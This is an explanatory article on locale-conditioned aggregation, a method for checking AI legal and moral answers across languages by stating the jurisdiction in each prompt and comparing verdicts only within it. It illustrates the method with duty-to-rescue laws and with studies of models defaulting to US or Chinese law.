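# Locale-conditioned aggregation: requiring AI answers to agree across languages only within the same jurisdiction or culture

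## Checking AI judgments by asking in several languages

Locale-conditioned aggregation is a way to check an AI language model's legal and moral answers when no answer key exists. The checker asks the model the same question in several languages, states in each version which country's law or which culture's norms apply, and expects agreement only among answers about the same country or culture. The method combines ideas from research on voting over repeated answers, consistency tests and multilingual models, but it is not an established method with its own literature. It is still unclear whether the combination can catch a model's contradictions without treating real differences between legal systems and cultures as errors.

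Legal and moral judgments, unlike arithmetic, rarely come with an answer key. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) point out that nobody learns whether a jailed suspect would have reoffended, and that people may disagree about the right decision. They worry more about models that outperform the people grading them. Chess engines already do this. A human can see that the engine won the game but usually can't tell whether a particular move was right.

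Comparing a model's answers with one another avoids part of this problem. If a model says in one reply that an act is lawful and in another that it is unlawful under the same law, at least one reply is false, and a grader can see that without knowing which. Agreement doesn't show that the answers are correct, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

### Voting over repeated answers

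Tests of whether a model's answers fit together have a long history in machine learning, as Fluri and colleagues note. Self-consistency, a method from 2022, uses agreement for another purpose: to get better answers. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, had a model write out its reasoning before answering, and had it do so many times with some randomness in the wording. They then threw the reasoning away and kept the commonest final answer. For $m$ sampled answers $a_1, \dots, a_m$, the method picks

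$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a),$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$ is 1 if the $i$-th answer equals $a$ and 0 otherwise. The procedure needs no human labels and no further training. With 40 samples per question, Google's PaLM-540B model went from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

Wang and colleagues supposed that correct lines of reasoning agree on an answer more often than faulty ones do. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains this statistically. If the answers are independent and each has a better than 50% chance of being right, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of answers grows. Voting can work even when each answer is right only 30% of the time, if the right answers are all the same and the wrong ones are spread over many values.

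That second route isn't available for a yes-or-no question, because all wrong answers are the same. If eleven independent answers to such a question are each right with probability 0.3, the majority is right only about 8% of the time, compared with 30% for a single answer.

It is also doubtful that the answers are independent. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several steps of common-sense reasoning, PaLM-540B scored 75.3% with single answers and 81.6% with a vote of forty. If the answers had been independent, each with a 75% chance of being right, the vote would almost never have failed. The most likely explanation is that the model repeats the same mistake on some questions, which voting can't correct.

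Wang and colleagues note that self-consistency also needs answers from a fixed set, although they suggest extending it to free text wherever one can define whether two answers agree or contradict each other. Legal and moral answers usually run to several paragraphs. To count them, a checker has to reduce each one to its verdict, such as lawful or unlawful, permissible or wrong.

### Consistency as a test

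Fluri and colleagues look for disagreement between a model's answers to find faults, whereas self-consistency uses agreement to improve answers. Their checks rely on a rule that people can verify: if a set of inputs satisfies some relation $P$, then the true answers, whatever they are, must satisfy some relation $Q$. A model is consistent if its answers satisfy $Q$ whenever the inputs satisfy $P$, and one counterexample shows that the model is wrong somewhere. In the simplest case, $P$ means "these two inputs ask the same thing" and $Q$ means "these two answers match".

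Two of their experiments dealt with law. In the first, they asked GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, for bail decisions on 1,560 suspects, then asked again after making each criminal record clearly better or clearly worse. In 78 cases, or 5%, the model refused bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one. We can tell that something went wrong in these cases without knowing the correct bail decision.

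The second experiment used a small classifier trained to predict violations of the European Convention on Human Rights. When the researchers reworded one randomly chosen fact of a case, the prediction hardly changed. Rewording the fact that carried the most weight in the classifier flipped half of the "no violation" predictions, while flips in the other direction occurred in only 7% of cases. A model can therefore look stable when facts are reworded at random but change its prediction when someone deliberately rewords the fact it relies on most.

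Some inconsistency is due to chance, because the same model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Fluri and colleagues measured this by asking identical forecasting questions four times each. Chance accounted for less than 20% of the large discrepancies they had found between paraphrases. Anyone comparing languages needs the same control to avoid mistaking random variation for an effect of language.

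They say explicitly that passing such checks does not justify absolute trust in a model. A model that answered "lawful" to every question would pass any test that only checks whether answers match.

A second limitation they mention matters more here. Inconsistency implies an error only if $P$ holds, and they concede that some of their paraphrases might plausibly describe a different event from the original, in which case two different answers could both be right. A translation is a kind of paraphrase, and a legal question that names no country may become a different question in translation.

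### From paraphrases to languages

Comparing answers across languages, like self-consistency, can be used to raise scores. *Cross-lingual Prompting* (2023) describes an early version in which a model reasons about one problem in several languages and a vote selects the most common answer. The hope is that a mistake in Swahili and a mistake in German will differ more than two mistakes in German.

*Cross-Lingual Consistency* (2025) provides some evidence for this in mathematics. It tested Gemma2-9B, a small Google model, on school problems in eleven languages. Voting over ten answers in English, the best single language, gave 88.0% accuracy, while voting over eleven answers drawn from all the languages gave 90.8%. Using ten times as many answers added less than another percentage point, and including some languages lowered accuracy.

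Gupta, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Found in Translation*, measured how consistently models answer across languages. They put the same prompts to twelve models in 30 languages, translated the replies into English and scored each one against the model's own English reply. For factual prompts, the score reflected both how much of the non-English reply was supported by the English one and how much of the English reply's content appeared in the non-English one. Consistency was low overall, but higher for the stronger proprietary models. When the researchers translated English answers into another language and back, the results scored only 0.86 to 0.94 against the originals, so part of the shortfall comes from the measurement method.

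Current work also rewards models during training for giving consistent answers across languages. Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2026) do this for mathematics in *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models*.

Most of this research uses questions that have the same answer everywhere, such as arithmetic problems. Gupta and colleagues chose factual prompts on subjects such as chemistry and African history, and left out matters of opinion such as which cities have the best nightlife. They also tested whether replies to people in distress used the same kinds of empathetic expression in every language, and treated differences as inconsistency. That standard is more debatable, since norms for comforting a stranger may well vary between cultures. Gupta and colleagues name legal services among the fields where predictable behaviour across languages matters most, but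 in law the assumption that a question has one answer everywhere is false.

Explaining where this approach fails requires separating the prompt language from the frame, which these experiments could safely treat as one. The prompt language is the language the question is asked in. The frame is the jurisdiction or culture whose rules or norms the model should apply. If someone asks about Spanish law in Turkish, the prompt language is Turkish and the frame is Spain. A pooled majority vote ignores frames. The checker asks the question in every language, names no jurisdiction or culture, and takes the most common verdict. This is Wang and colleagues' method with languages in place of repeated samples.

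### Must a bystander help a stranger?

Legal systems differ on whether the law requires a passer-by to help a stranger in mortal danger when helping carries no risk, and their statutes are short enough to compare.

- Germany imposes a duty. Section 323c of the Criminal Code applies in an accident, a common danger or an emergency, when help is necessary and one can reasonably expect it of the person, in particular when helping involves no substantial danger and no breach of other important duties. The maximum penalty is one year in prison or a fine. In a case that Maastricht University's *German Amtsgericht on the duty to rescue* describes, a local court imposed fines of 2,400 to 3,600 euros.

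- France has a duty with a much heavier penalty, up to five years in prison and a fine of 75,000 euros. Article 223-6 of the Penal Code covers anyone who deliberately withholds help that they could have given a person in peril, without risk to themselves or others, by acting or by calling for help. In a written reply to a member of parliament, the Assemblée nationale's *Soins en urgence à des personnes accidentées sur la voie publique* (2018), the justice ministry added that the courts demand both kinds of help where the situation calls for both, and that the help need not succeed. The same article contains a separate offence of failing to prevent certain crimes, a distinction drawn in the text of a Cour de cassation (2013) judgment.

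- Spain, in article 195 of its Criminal Code, requires help for a person who is defenceless and in manifest and serious danger, if the helper can give it without risk to themselves or others. Someone who cannot help in person must urgently seek help from others. The penalty is a fine of three to twelve months, which Spanish courts calculate as a daily amount. Prison becomes possible if the person who fails to help also caused the accident.

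- Turkey defines the victim differently. Article 98 of its Penal Code, in the English translation in Lewik's *Failure in the duty of assistance or notification*, protects people who cannot look after themselves because of age, illness, injury or any other reason. A person who neither gives such help as their circumstances allow nor immediately notifies the authorities faces up to one year in prison or a fine, and one to three years if the victim dies.

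- Québec places the duty in its Charter of Human Rights and Freedoms. Section 2, which the National Assembly of Québec enacted, gives every human being whose life is in peril a right to assistance, and obliges every person to provide it personally or by calling for aid. The French text, reproduced by Kaufman, in *Chapter C-12 (Charter of Human Rights and Freedoms)*, makes exceptions for risk to the helper or third parties and for any other reasonable ground. The section itself sets no fine or prison term.

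- Vermont, in the United States, requires reasonable assistance from a person who knows that someone else faces grave physical harm. According to Justia's *2018 Vermont Statutes* (2018), the duty lapses if helping would be dangerous, would interfere with important duties owed to others, or is unnecessary because others are already helping. A wilful violation carries a fine of at most $100, as FindLaw's *Vermont Statutes Title 12. Court Procedure, § 519. Emergency medical care* records. A separate provision, the Vermont Legislature's *No duty to aid*, excludes terminally ill patients who take a lethal dose of medication themselves.

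- England has no general duty. The UK Supreme Court's *Tindall and another v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police* (2024) restated the rule for negligence, the part of civil law under which injured people claim compensation: a person generally has no common law duty to protect another from harm. Exceptions exist, for instance where someone has taken on responsibility for the victim or has special control over the source of the danger. English criminal law has no general offence of failing to rescue a stranger either.

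If the verdict is simply "duty" or "no duty", the correct one for an unconnected bystander is "duty" in the first six places and "no duty" in England. This verdict leaves out details such as the penalty. A hundred-dollar fine and five years in prison both count as "duty", so a model could get the verdict right for France while badly misstating the penalty.

A model that answers "duty" in every language and for every country is perfectly consistent but wrong about English law. Answering "no duty" everywhere would be just as consistent and wrong about six countries. A pooled majority vote pushes answers towards this uniformity. If the question named no country, the vote would probably settle on "duty", because most of the languages involved are the main languages of countries that impose one. An English-language reply that correctly described English law would then be counted as the error.

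Disagreement about the same jurisdiction, though, can't be excused as a difference between legal systems. Suppose someone asks the model in German whether English law obliges a passer-by to rescue a stranger, and the answer is no. Someone else asks the same question in Turkish, and the answer is yes, with up to a year in prison. The penalty in the second answer comes from Turkish law. Because both answers are about English law, a checker can tell that one must be wrong without reading either country's statutes.

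## Why the language of a question does not settle which law or culture applies

The language of a question reveals little about which law applies. Someone who asks in English whether a passer-by must help a stranger could be in England or Vermont, which have different laws on this.

A model that receives such a question without a country can ask for one, answer in general terms or pick one itself. A country or culture that the model picks is an implicit frame. An explicit frame is one that the prompt states, for example "under the law of Québec". The prompt language is the obvious clue for a guess, but it is a poor one, because languages and legal systems overlap in both directions. Nine places enact their laws in the following languages (Switzerland also uses Italian):

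| | German | French | English | Spanish | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | yes | yes | – | – | – |
| Germany | yes | – | – | – | – |
| France | – | yes | – | – | – |
| Québec | – | yes | yes | – | – |
| England | – | – | yes | – | – |
| Spain | – | – | – | yes | – |
| Mexico | – | – | – | yes | – |
| Egypt | – | – | – | – | yes |
| Jordan | – | – | – | – | yes |

Switzerland and Québec each have one body of law in more than one language. A question about Swiss tenancy law should get the same answer in German and in French, because the German and French texts of the law are equally authentic. If the answers conflict, a checker has found a real inconsistency.

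French, by contrast, is used in three of these legal systems, so the same French sentence can require three different answers. *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) counts 29 countries in all with French as an official language. Arabic is official in more than twenty.

The combinations marked with a dash occur too, because people move. An Arabic-speaking tenant in Berlin needs German tenancy law, and a Mexican worker in Montréal who asks in Spanish about unpaid overtime needs the law of Québec. These people write in the language they know best, and they are less likely than locals to notice that an answer describes the wrong country's rules.

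Cultures match languages even less closely than jurisdictions do. Spanish speakers in Madrid and La Paz don't share all their norms, and neighbours who speak the same language may belong to different religious communities.

### What models assume when nobody names a country

Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, tested how models respond when a prompt doesn't specify a country. They wrote 60 short prompts on topics that vary heavily by country, such as "Minimum wage setting mechanisms" and "Tax filing and payment procedures", and removed the names of countries, statutes and agencies. A bilingual researcher produced matching versions in English and Mandarin Chinese.

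Seven models answered, four from American developers (GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini-3-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B) and three from Chinese ones (DeepSeek-Chat and two Qwen models). Each model answered under three conditions that differed in the system prompt, which is the standing instruction a developer places before the user's message. One condition had no system prompt, another asked for a direct and concise answer, and the last demanded a single best answer.

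This gave 60 × 2 × 7 × 3 = 2,520 replies. An annotator labelled each reply by hand without seeing which model had written it. The label recorded whether the reply used the rules of the US, China, another single place, several places or no particular place. A sixth label covered refusals and off-topic replies.

With no system prompt, most replies to questions in English did not settle on one country's law. The American models used US law in 29.2% of these replies, compared several countries in 35.0% and stayed general in 34.6%. Replies to questions in Chinese used a single country's law more often. The American models applied Chinese law in 42.9% of them, and the Chinese models in 61.7%.

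Requiring a single answer removed most of the models' caution in English. Across all seven models, 74.5% of replies to English questions then used US law, while 53.3% of replies to Chinese questions used Chinese law. About 43% of the Chinese-language replies still described no particular country, so the instruction didn't always make the models choose one.

The developer's home country had less effect than one might expect. Under the same instruction, the Chinese models applied US law to English questions more often than the American models did (81.1% against 69.6%), while the American models applied Chinese law to Chinese questions more often than the Chinese models did (58.8% against 46.1%).

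To measure what changes with the language, Wang and Suresh subtract one share from another. For a given system prompt and group of models, let $p_c^{(\ell)}$ be the share of replies to questions in language $\ell$ that use the law of country $c$. The two language gaps are

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{CN}} = p_{\mathrm{CN}}^{(\mathrm{ZH})} - p_{\mathrm{CN}}^{(\mathrm{EN})}, \qquad \Delta_{\mathrm{US}} = p_{\mathrm{US}}^{(\mathrm{EN})} - p_{\mathrm{US}}^{(\mathrm{ZH})},$$

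where ZH stands for Chinese and EN for English. A gap of zero means that a country's law appears equally often in both languages. A positive gap means that Chinese law appears more often in replies to Chinese questions, or US law in replies to English ones. In percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets, the gaps were:

| Models | System prompt | China gap | US gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | none | 42.5 (17.1 to 65.0) | 28.3 (17.1 to 40.4) |
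| American | direct and concise | 44.6 (15.0 to 70.8) | 28.7 (10.8 to 47.5) |
| American | single answer | 57.9 (20.4 to 84.6) | 69.6 (55.8 to 81.7) |
| Chinese | none | 53.9 (42.2 to 66.1) | 15.0 (5.6 to 24.4) |
| Chinese | direct and concise | 44.4 (27.2 to 60.6) | 17.2 (8.3 to 27.2) |
| Chinese | single answer | 45.6 (18.9 to 75.0) | 75.6 (66.7 to 84.4) |

The intervals come from recalculating the gaps on 5,000 random resamples of the models and prompts. Many are wide, as expected with only three or four models in a group, but none includes zero. Both gaps were also positive in each of the seven models under each of the three system prompts, though the models differed in degree. Over all conditions, GPT-5.4 used US law for 25% of the English questions and Gemini-3-Flash for 54%.

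To check the labels, a second annotator relabelled 150 replies and agreed with the original label on 125 (83.3%). Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.78 for the six labels and 0.72 for the simpler question of whether a reply had settled on one country. Labelling errors on this scale could shift a result by several percentage points but could hardly produce gaps of 40 or 70 points.

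The cause of the gaps is less clear, and Wang and Suresh do not claim that language caused them. A translation never matches its original exactly, and companies that serve models over the internet may add hidden instructions about location. The Chinese prompts may also have contained more clues about location than the English ones. They use simplified characters, which are standard in mainland China and Singapore but not in Taiwan or Hong Kong, and one contains the term for administrative reconsideration, which also names a mainland statute. Some of the guesses that the questions were about China were therefore reasonable. The cause matters little when comparing verdicts across languages, because the replies still described different countries.

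The audit covers only two languages, and its prompts are bare noun phrases, whereas real questions usually contain more context. *WildSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,077 English questions that people had put to chatbots. When a question gave no sign of a jurisdiction, three models, including GPT-5.4, defaulted to American laws, institutions or norms in about 9% of replies, and in about 13% when they could search the web. These rates are far below 74.5%, but they measure something different. Only 247 of the collected questions were legal, and many of the others, such as which foods are high in protein, hardly depend on a country at all.

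### One language, many countries

The English–Chinese comparison can't show which country's answer a model gives when twenty countries share a language. Mor-Lan and colleagues built a test for this from 44 questions with short factual answers that vary by place, such as the legal drinking age, the emergency phone number and the date of the constitution. Annotators translated the questions into twelve languages, including Spanish, French, Hindi and Korean, and recorded the right answers for 49 combinations of language and country, 2,156 answers in all. They had to keep the questions ambiguous. In Hebrew, for instance, they had to use the general word for a parliament, because "Knesset" would have pointed to Israel.

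The researchers put the questions to 32 models without naming a place and counted how often the replies included the American answer. Some overlap is innocent, because another country may happen to have the same rule. Their measure of US bias therefore subtracts the overlap that one would expect:

$$B_{US} = P_{\mathrm{obs}}(A_{US}) - P_{\mathrm{exp}}(A_{US}).$$

Here $P_{\mathrm{obs}}$ is the share of a model's replies that include the American answer $A_{US}$, and $P_{\mathrm{exp}}$ is the share of correct answers, across the places where the language is spoken, that match $A_{US}$. Averaged over the eleven languages other than English, American answers appeared in 50% of replies, against an expected 26%, a bias of 0.24. The bias of individual models ranged from about zero (Falcon 3) to 0.42 (Grok 4).

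The 50% looks worse than it is because it includes replies that mention the American answer alongside a correct local one, which made up 17.5% of all replies. In another 8.7%, the model chose an answer that holds in the US and in some countries that speak the language, but not in others. For example, a model gave 911 as the emergency number in reply to a Spanish question, which is right for Mexico but wrong for Spain. In 6.5%, the American answer replaced the local one, as when a model answered a French question about the signing of the constitution with 17 September 1787.

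The bias was only 0.05 for the three questions that Mor-Lan and colleagues classify as law, but this does not show that legal questions in general have little bias. They put questions about the drinking age, parental leave and turning right on a red light, which are also legal matters, in a category on state and country, where the bias was 0.30.

Countries that share a language were not represented equally either. Spain, Mexico, Argentina and the US were over-represented in replies to Spanish questions, while Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador were under-represented. In replies to French questions, France was over-represented, while Haiti, Mali and the Democratic Republic of the Congo were under-represented. On a logarithmic scale, the number of speakers explains about 41% of the variation between places. A Haitian who writes in French, an official language of Haiti, may still get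 an answer about France.

The researchers then repeated the test with the place stated, in the form "Locale: Mexico. What is the currency?" An American answer to this prompt is an error, whereas without a stated place it reveals the model's default. The more accurate models made fewer errors, but American answers made up a larger share of the errors that remained. Among models with more than 70% accuracy, the correlation between accuracy and that share was 0.64. Stating the place therefore removes the need to guess it but doesn't guarantee that the model will answer for that place. Experiments that vary the language and the stated country together measure how often it does.

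Another AI model did the scoring and matched human judgment in 92% of a sample of 80. The test covers facts but not moral norms, so it is only indirect evidence about how models guess at a culture.

### Asking, stating the scope or covering several places

When a legal question doesn't name a country, Wang and Suresh prefer that a chatbot ask where the user is. If it must answer before it knows, they recommend a short outline for several jurisdictions. If it answers for only one, they want it to name that jurisdiction at the start.

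OpenAI (2025) writes in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, that the assistant should weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of asking the user a question. If a user asks about colleges in Rochester, the assistant should answer for the city in New York State and mention that there are other Rochesters. If a user asks for the Giants' roster, it should find out which of several sports teams they mean, unless it already has a clue.

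This reasoning is easy to write down. Let $p$ be the chance that the guessed country is right, $L$ the cost to the user of acting on the wrong country's rule, and $c$ the cost of one more exchange with the chatbot. Let $d$ be the chance that a user who reads "this applies in the United States" realises that it doesn't apply to them. The expected costs are then

$$\text{silent guess: } (1-p)L, \qquad \text{stated guess: } (1-p)\big[(1-d)L + dc\big], \qquad \text{asking: } c.$$

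As an invented example, suppose an AI guesses correctly which law or culture applies nine times in ten, users notice a wrong guess eight times in ten when the answer states it, and an extra exchange counts as a loss of 1. If acting on the wrong rule is a loss of 100, as it might be in an eviction, the average loss is 10 for a silent guess, about 2.1 for a stated guess and 1 for asking the user first. If acting on the wrong rule is a loss of only 5, the averages are 0.5, 0.18 and 1, so stating the guess is best. Whatever the exact numbers, a stated guess is better than a silent one if a wrong answer is worse than an extra exchange and users sometimes notice a wrong guess.

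Asking the user doesn't always solve the problem, though the sum assumes it does. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) lists conditions that make a clarifying question worthwhile, among them that the user can answer it and that the model can correctly answer the clarified question. It gives "in the US" and "in Canada" as an example of readings that a model can usefully tell apart. Most people know where they live but may not know whose law governs their case, for instance if they work from home for a foreign employer. Conflict-of-laws rules exist because this can be hard to determine. And if a model is reliable on French labour law but not on Malian labour law, establishing that the user lives in Mali helps only if the model's answer then discloses that weakness. Repeated questions also burden users, and Wang and Suresh expect that burden to fall on newcomers who don't yet know the local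 terms.

Covering several places saves the user a follow-up exchange but makes the answer longer. Somebody also has to choose the places, and the choice is skewed if the model makes it. Mor-Lan and colleagues compared models before and after instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests. The tuned versions listed more answers per question, and the more answers a model had added, the more its US bias had risen (a correlation of 0.95). A Bolivian could easily get a list that includes Spain, Mexico and the US but not Bolivia. Lists work better when the verdicts fall into a few groups, as they do for the duty to rescue.

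In practice, chatbots rarely ask for clarification. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models 1,000 questions, of which 575 were ambiguous, some because they left out the region. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised a majority of the ambiguous ones, though they also wrongly flagged many clear ones. But when they were simply given a question, they nearly always answered it. Even the Claude models, which asked for clarification most often, did so on only about 5% of the ambiguous questions. Models asked even less often when they were also given relevant Wikipedia passages.

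Those models are now old (GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 were among the newest), but later ones have drawn similar complaints. Legal experts in *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026) found that chatbots failed to ask for facts that a sound legal analysis needs. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, did not ask people who had been in a car accident about neurological injuries. OpenAI concedes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that the Model Spec is partly a target and that the company's models don't yet fully meet it.

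### Why a checker has to state the frame

Someone who compares answers across languages can't rely on any of these remedies. An automated test has no user to answer a clarifying question, and an answer that covers five countries may contain five different conclusions. Guessing which law or culture applies can also produce misleading agreement. If a model defaults to American law in French, Hindi and Korean, its answers will match but will be based on the wrong law for nearly everyone who asks in those languages.

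A checker could still leave the country open, see which one each reply picked, and compare only the replies that picked the same one. In Wang and Suresh's data, this would leave few pairs to compare. When they told models to give a single answer, they had 420 pairs of replies, each made up of one model's answers to the same question in English and in Chinese. By their percentages, only 3 of the English replies used Chinese law. Of the Chinese replies, 10 used US law and 4 used the law of some other single country. At most 17 pairs, or 4%, can therefore have used the same country's law.

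In nearly all the remaining pairs, the two replies used the laws of different countries or at least one of them didn't settle on a country. Fluri and colleagues require that the two inputs to a consistency check amount to the same question. These pairs don't meet that condition, so a difference between the verdicts isn't evidence of an error. If the checker names the country in every prompt, all 420 pairs become comparable, as long as the model follows the instruction. The checker can then also test answers under the law of Haiti or Bolivia, which a model seldom uses when the prompt names no country.

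## Voting within a stated frame compared with one vote over all languages

Once every prompt names a country or culture as its frame, a checker can treat the answer in each language as a vote. Locale-conditioned aggregation differs from a single majority vote over all languages in two ways: the prompt states the frame, and the checker never combines votes from different frames.

### The procedure

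For a single question, the checker works through these steps:

1. Fix the question and the possible verdicts, such as "yes", "no" and "unclear" for the duty to rescue.
2. Choose the frames and write one into each prompt, for example "under the law of England" or "under the law of Germany".
3. Translate the whole prompt, including the frame, into every prompt language.
4. Put each version to the model several times, reduce every reply to its verdict, and take the commonest one as the verdict for that language.
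5. Count the languages' verdicts separately for each frame. The commonest is the verdict for that frame.
6. Flag each language whose verdict differs from the majority under the same frame, so that someone can read the answer.

The name of the frame needs as much care in translation as the question. A translator who turns "the law of England" into "British law" has changed the question, because Scotland has its own legal system. Elhady and colleagues had a model translate maths problems and acknowledge that the translations were noisy, but they found that a majority vote over many answers made up for much of the noise. Voting can't correct a misnamed country, because every answer in that language will be about the wrong law. A person should therefore check how each country's name appears in each language. This takes little work, since the same phrase can be reused for every question.

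With $L$ languages, let $v_\ell$ be the verdict in language $\ell$ when the prompt names no frame, and $v_{f,\ell}$ the verdict in that language when the prompt names frame $f$. The pooled vote and the vote within a frame are

$$\hat{v}_{\text{pooled}} = \arg\max_{v} \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \mathbb{1}(v_\ell = v), \qquad \hat{v}_f = \arg\max_{v} \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \mathbb{1}(v_{f,\ell} = v).$$

The pooled vote produces one verdict for everybody, while the vote within a frame produces one verdict per country or culture. Within-frame agreement is the share of pairs of languages that reach the same verdict under one frame:

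$$A_f = \frac{2}{L(L-1)} \sum_{\ell < m} \mathbb{1}(v_{f,\ell} = v_{f,m}).$$

Taking one verdict per language discards some information, because a language with six "yes" replies out of ten counts as much as one with ten out of ten. Elhady and colleagues keep this information by averaging each answer's share of the replies over all languages. The two rules can give different results. If three languages answer "yes" in six replies out of ten and two answer "no" in all ten, "yes" wins the vote of languages by three to two, but its average share is 36%. One verdict per language makes it easier to see which language to examine. The checker should choose a rule before seeing the answers.

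### The votes have to answer the same question

Self-consistency gives a language model the same prompt many times, so all its votes concern the same question. Anthropologists who interview people about a culture can't assume this. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) presents a statistical model that uses agreement between informants to infer both the right answers to a questionnaire and how much each informant knows. Its first assumption, "Common Truth", is that one fixed answer key applies to all informants. It also assumes that informants answer independently. If the data violate an assumption, for instance because some informants' answers correlate negatively, this model does not apply.

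Prompts without a frame violate the first assumption. When Wang and Suresh gave American models no system prompt, 95.9% of the English-language replies that settled on one country used US law, and 98.1% of the Chinese-language ones used Chinese law. A vote over all those replies combines statements about two different legal systems.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes a similar problem in presidential elections. Voters might be deciding who best promotes the public good or who best satisfies the citizens' preferences, and the standard for a correct choice is ambiguous until someone settles which. Once that is settled, the mathematics of majority voting applies again. For a legal question, naming the country removes the ambiguity.

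A pooled vote can also be read more charitably. The encyclopedia also covers elections in which each voter judges a different fact, such as which option serves their own interest. Under suitable assumptions, the majority then tends to pick the option that is right for most voters. On this reading, a pooled "yes" on the duty to rescue means that most of the countries whose law the model applied impose a duty. That may be true, but it doesn't help someone in England who needs to know the law there. The verdict also depends on the choice of languages. If the checker swapped three of them for languages spoken in countries without a duty, the verdict could flip even though no country had changed its law.

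With many questions, a checker can test whether the answers follow a single key. The test takes a matrix of how often each pair of informants agrees, corrected for chance, and compares its two largest eigenvalues. If one shared pattern explains most of the agreement, the first eigenvalue is much larger than the second, and researchers conventionally look for a ratio above 3. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) applied this test to AI models playing four personas from each of 20 countries, with 310 trolley-problem scenarios per country. Every country passed, with a median ratio above 22 for both models tested. Since one model played all four personas for a country, a high ratio shows that the personas share a pattern, which need not be the pattern of the people who live there. A high ratio among languages would call for the same caution,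 but a low ratio among prompts without a frame would be a warning that their answers don't follow a single key.

Sometimes nobody knows in advance which informants belong in the same group. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) builds on a model that allows several consensus answers instead of one. Such a model could help with moral questions, where opinion within a country may divide along lines not stated in any prompt. It is rarely necessary for law, because the jurisdictions are known and the checker can write them into the prompt.

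### Counting the duty to help in both ways

Suppose a checker asks about the duty to rescue in five languages, first without naming a country, then under English law and then under German law. The answers below are invented:

| Frame in the prompt | English | German | French | Spanish | Turkish | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes, 4 to 1 |
| law of England | no | no | yes | no | no | no, 4 to 1 |
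| law of Germany | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes, 5 to 0 |

Without a stated frame, each answer is right for some country where people speak its language, but a single vote over all languages gives the wrong answer for England and marks the English answer as the error.

When the prompt names England, the vote gives the correct "no" and flags the French-language answer. If that answer mentions up to five years in prison, the model has applied French law instead of English law.

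Both votes split four to one, with 6 of the 10 language pairs matching, so the level of agreement doesn't distinguish them. The split comes from a difference between legal systems when no frame is stated, but from a mistake when the frame is English law.

Under German law all 10 pairs match, so within-frame agreement over both countries is 16 of 20 pairs, or 0.80. If the checker instead pooled the ten framed answers, there would be six "yes" and four "no", which gives 15 + 6 = 21 matching pairs out of 45, or 0.47.

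The gap comes from the 25 pairs that combine an answer about England with an answer about Germany. Twenty of them differ, as they should, because the two countries have different rules. The other five match only because the French-language answer about England is wrong.

Correcting the model's French answer would raise within-frame agreement from 0.80 to 1, but it would lower pooled agreement, measured over all ten answers, from 21 of 45 pairs (0.47) to 20 (0.44). Somebody choosing between the two versions by pooled agreement would therefore pick the one with the error. A model that answered "yes" all ten times would score 1 on both measures despite its wrong answers, so the checker also needs questions whose right answer is known to change with the country.

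How accurate is a model whose answers agree 80% of the time? Romney and colleagues' approach suggests a way to estimate this over a long list of yes-or-no questions. If two answers are independent and each is right with probability $a$, they match when both are right or both are wrong:

$$a^2 + (1-a)^2 = 0.8.$$

The equation has two solutions, $a \approx 0.89$ and $a \approx 0.11$. Romney and colleagues exclude solutions like the second by assuming that informants never do worse than guessing. That assumption is reasonable for people describing their own culture, but less safe for a model that applies French law whenever someone writes in French. Mistakes that several languages share also raise agreement without raising accuracy, so 89% would be an optimistic estimate.

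### Borrowing votes from other frames

Five votes per country are not many, so answers about other countries might help. Statisticians combine information in this way through partial pooling. A case study from the developers of Stan, a program for statistical modelling, illustrates this with 18 baseball players who each had 45 turns at bat early in the 1970 season. Roberto Clemente got a hit in 18 of his turns, a rate of 0.40. An estimate that treats all players as equally good gives everyone about 0.27. Over the rest of the season, Clemente got a hit in 127 of 367 turns, a rate of 0.35, which lies between the two estimates. For this reason, partial pooling moves each player's estimate part of the way towards the average.

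For verdicts, let $n$ be the number of answers under one frame, $p$ the share of them that are "yes", and $\bar{p}$ the average share over all frames. The case study's model implies the estimate

$$\text{estimate} = \frac{n p + k\bar{p}}{n + k}.$$

The number $k$ is how many imaginary answers, taken from the average, are added to each frame's own answers. When $k$ is zero, each frame's result depends only on its own answers, and as $k$ becomes very large, every frame's result approaches the average.

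For England in the invented example, $n = 5$, $p = 0.2$ and $\bar{p} = 0.6$, the average of 0.2 for England and 1 for Germany. The estimated share of "yes" then changes with $k$ as follows:

| $k$ | Estimate for England | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | no |
| 5 | 0.40 | no |
| 15 | 0.50 | tie |
| 45 | 0.56 | yes |

England's verdict stays "no" while $k$ is below 15, and borrowing changes it to "yes" above that. The threshold drops if more jurisdictions with a duty join the comparison. If the checker adds France, Spain, Turkey, Québec and Vermont, and the model answers "yes" for all of them in every language, the average rises to about 0.89. A $k$ of 4 is then enough to change England's verdict to "yes", even though neither English law nor any of the model's answers about it has changed.

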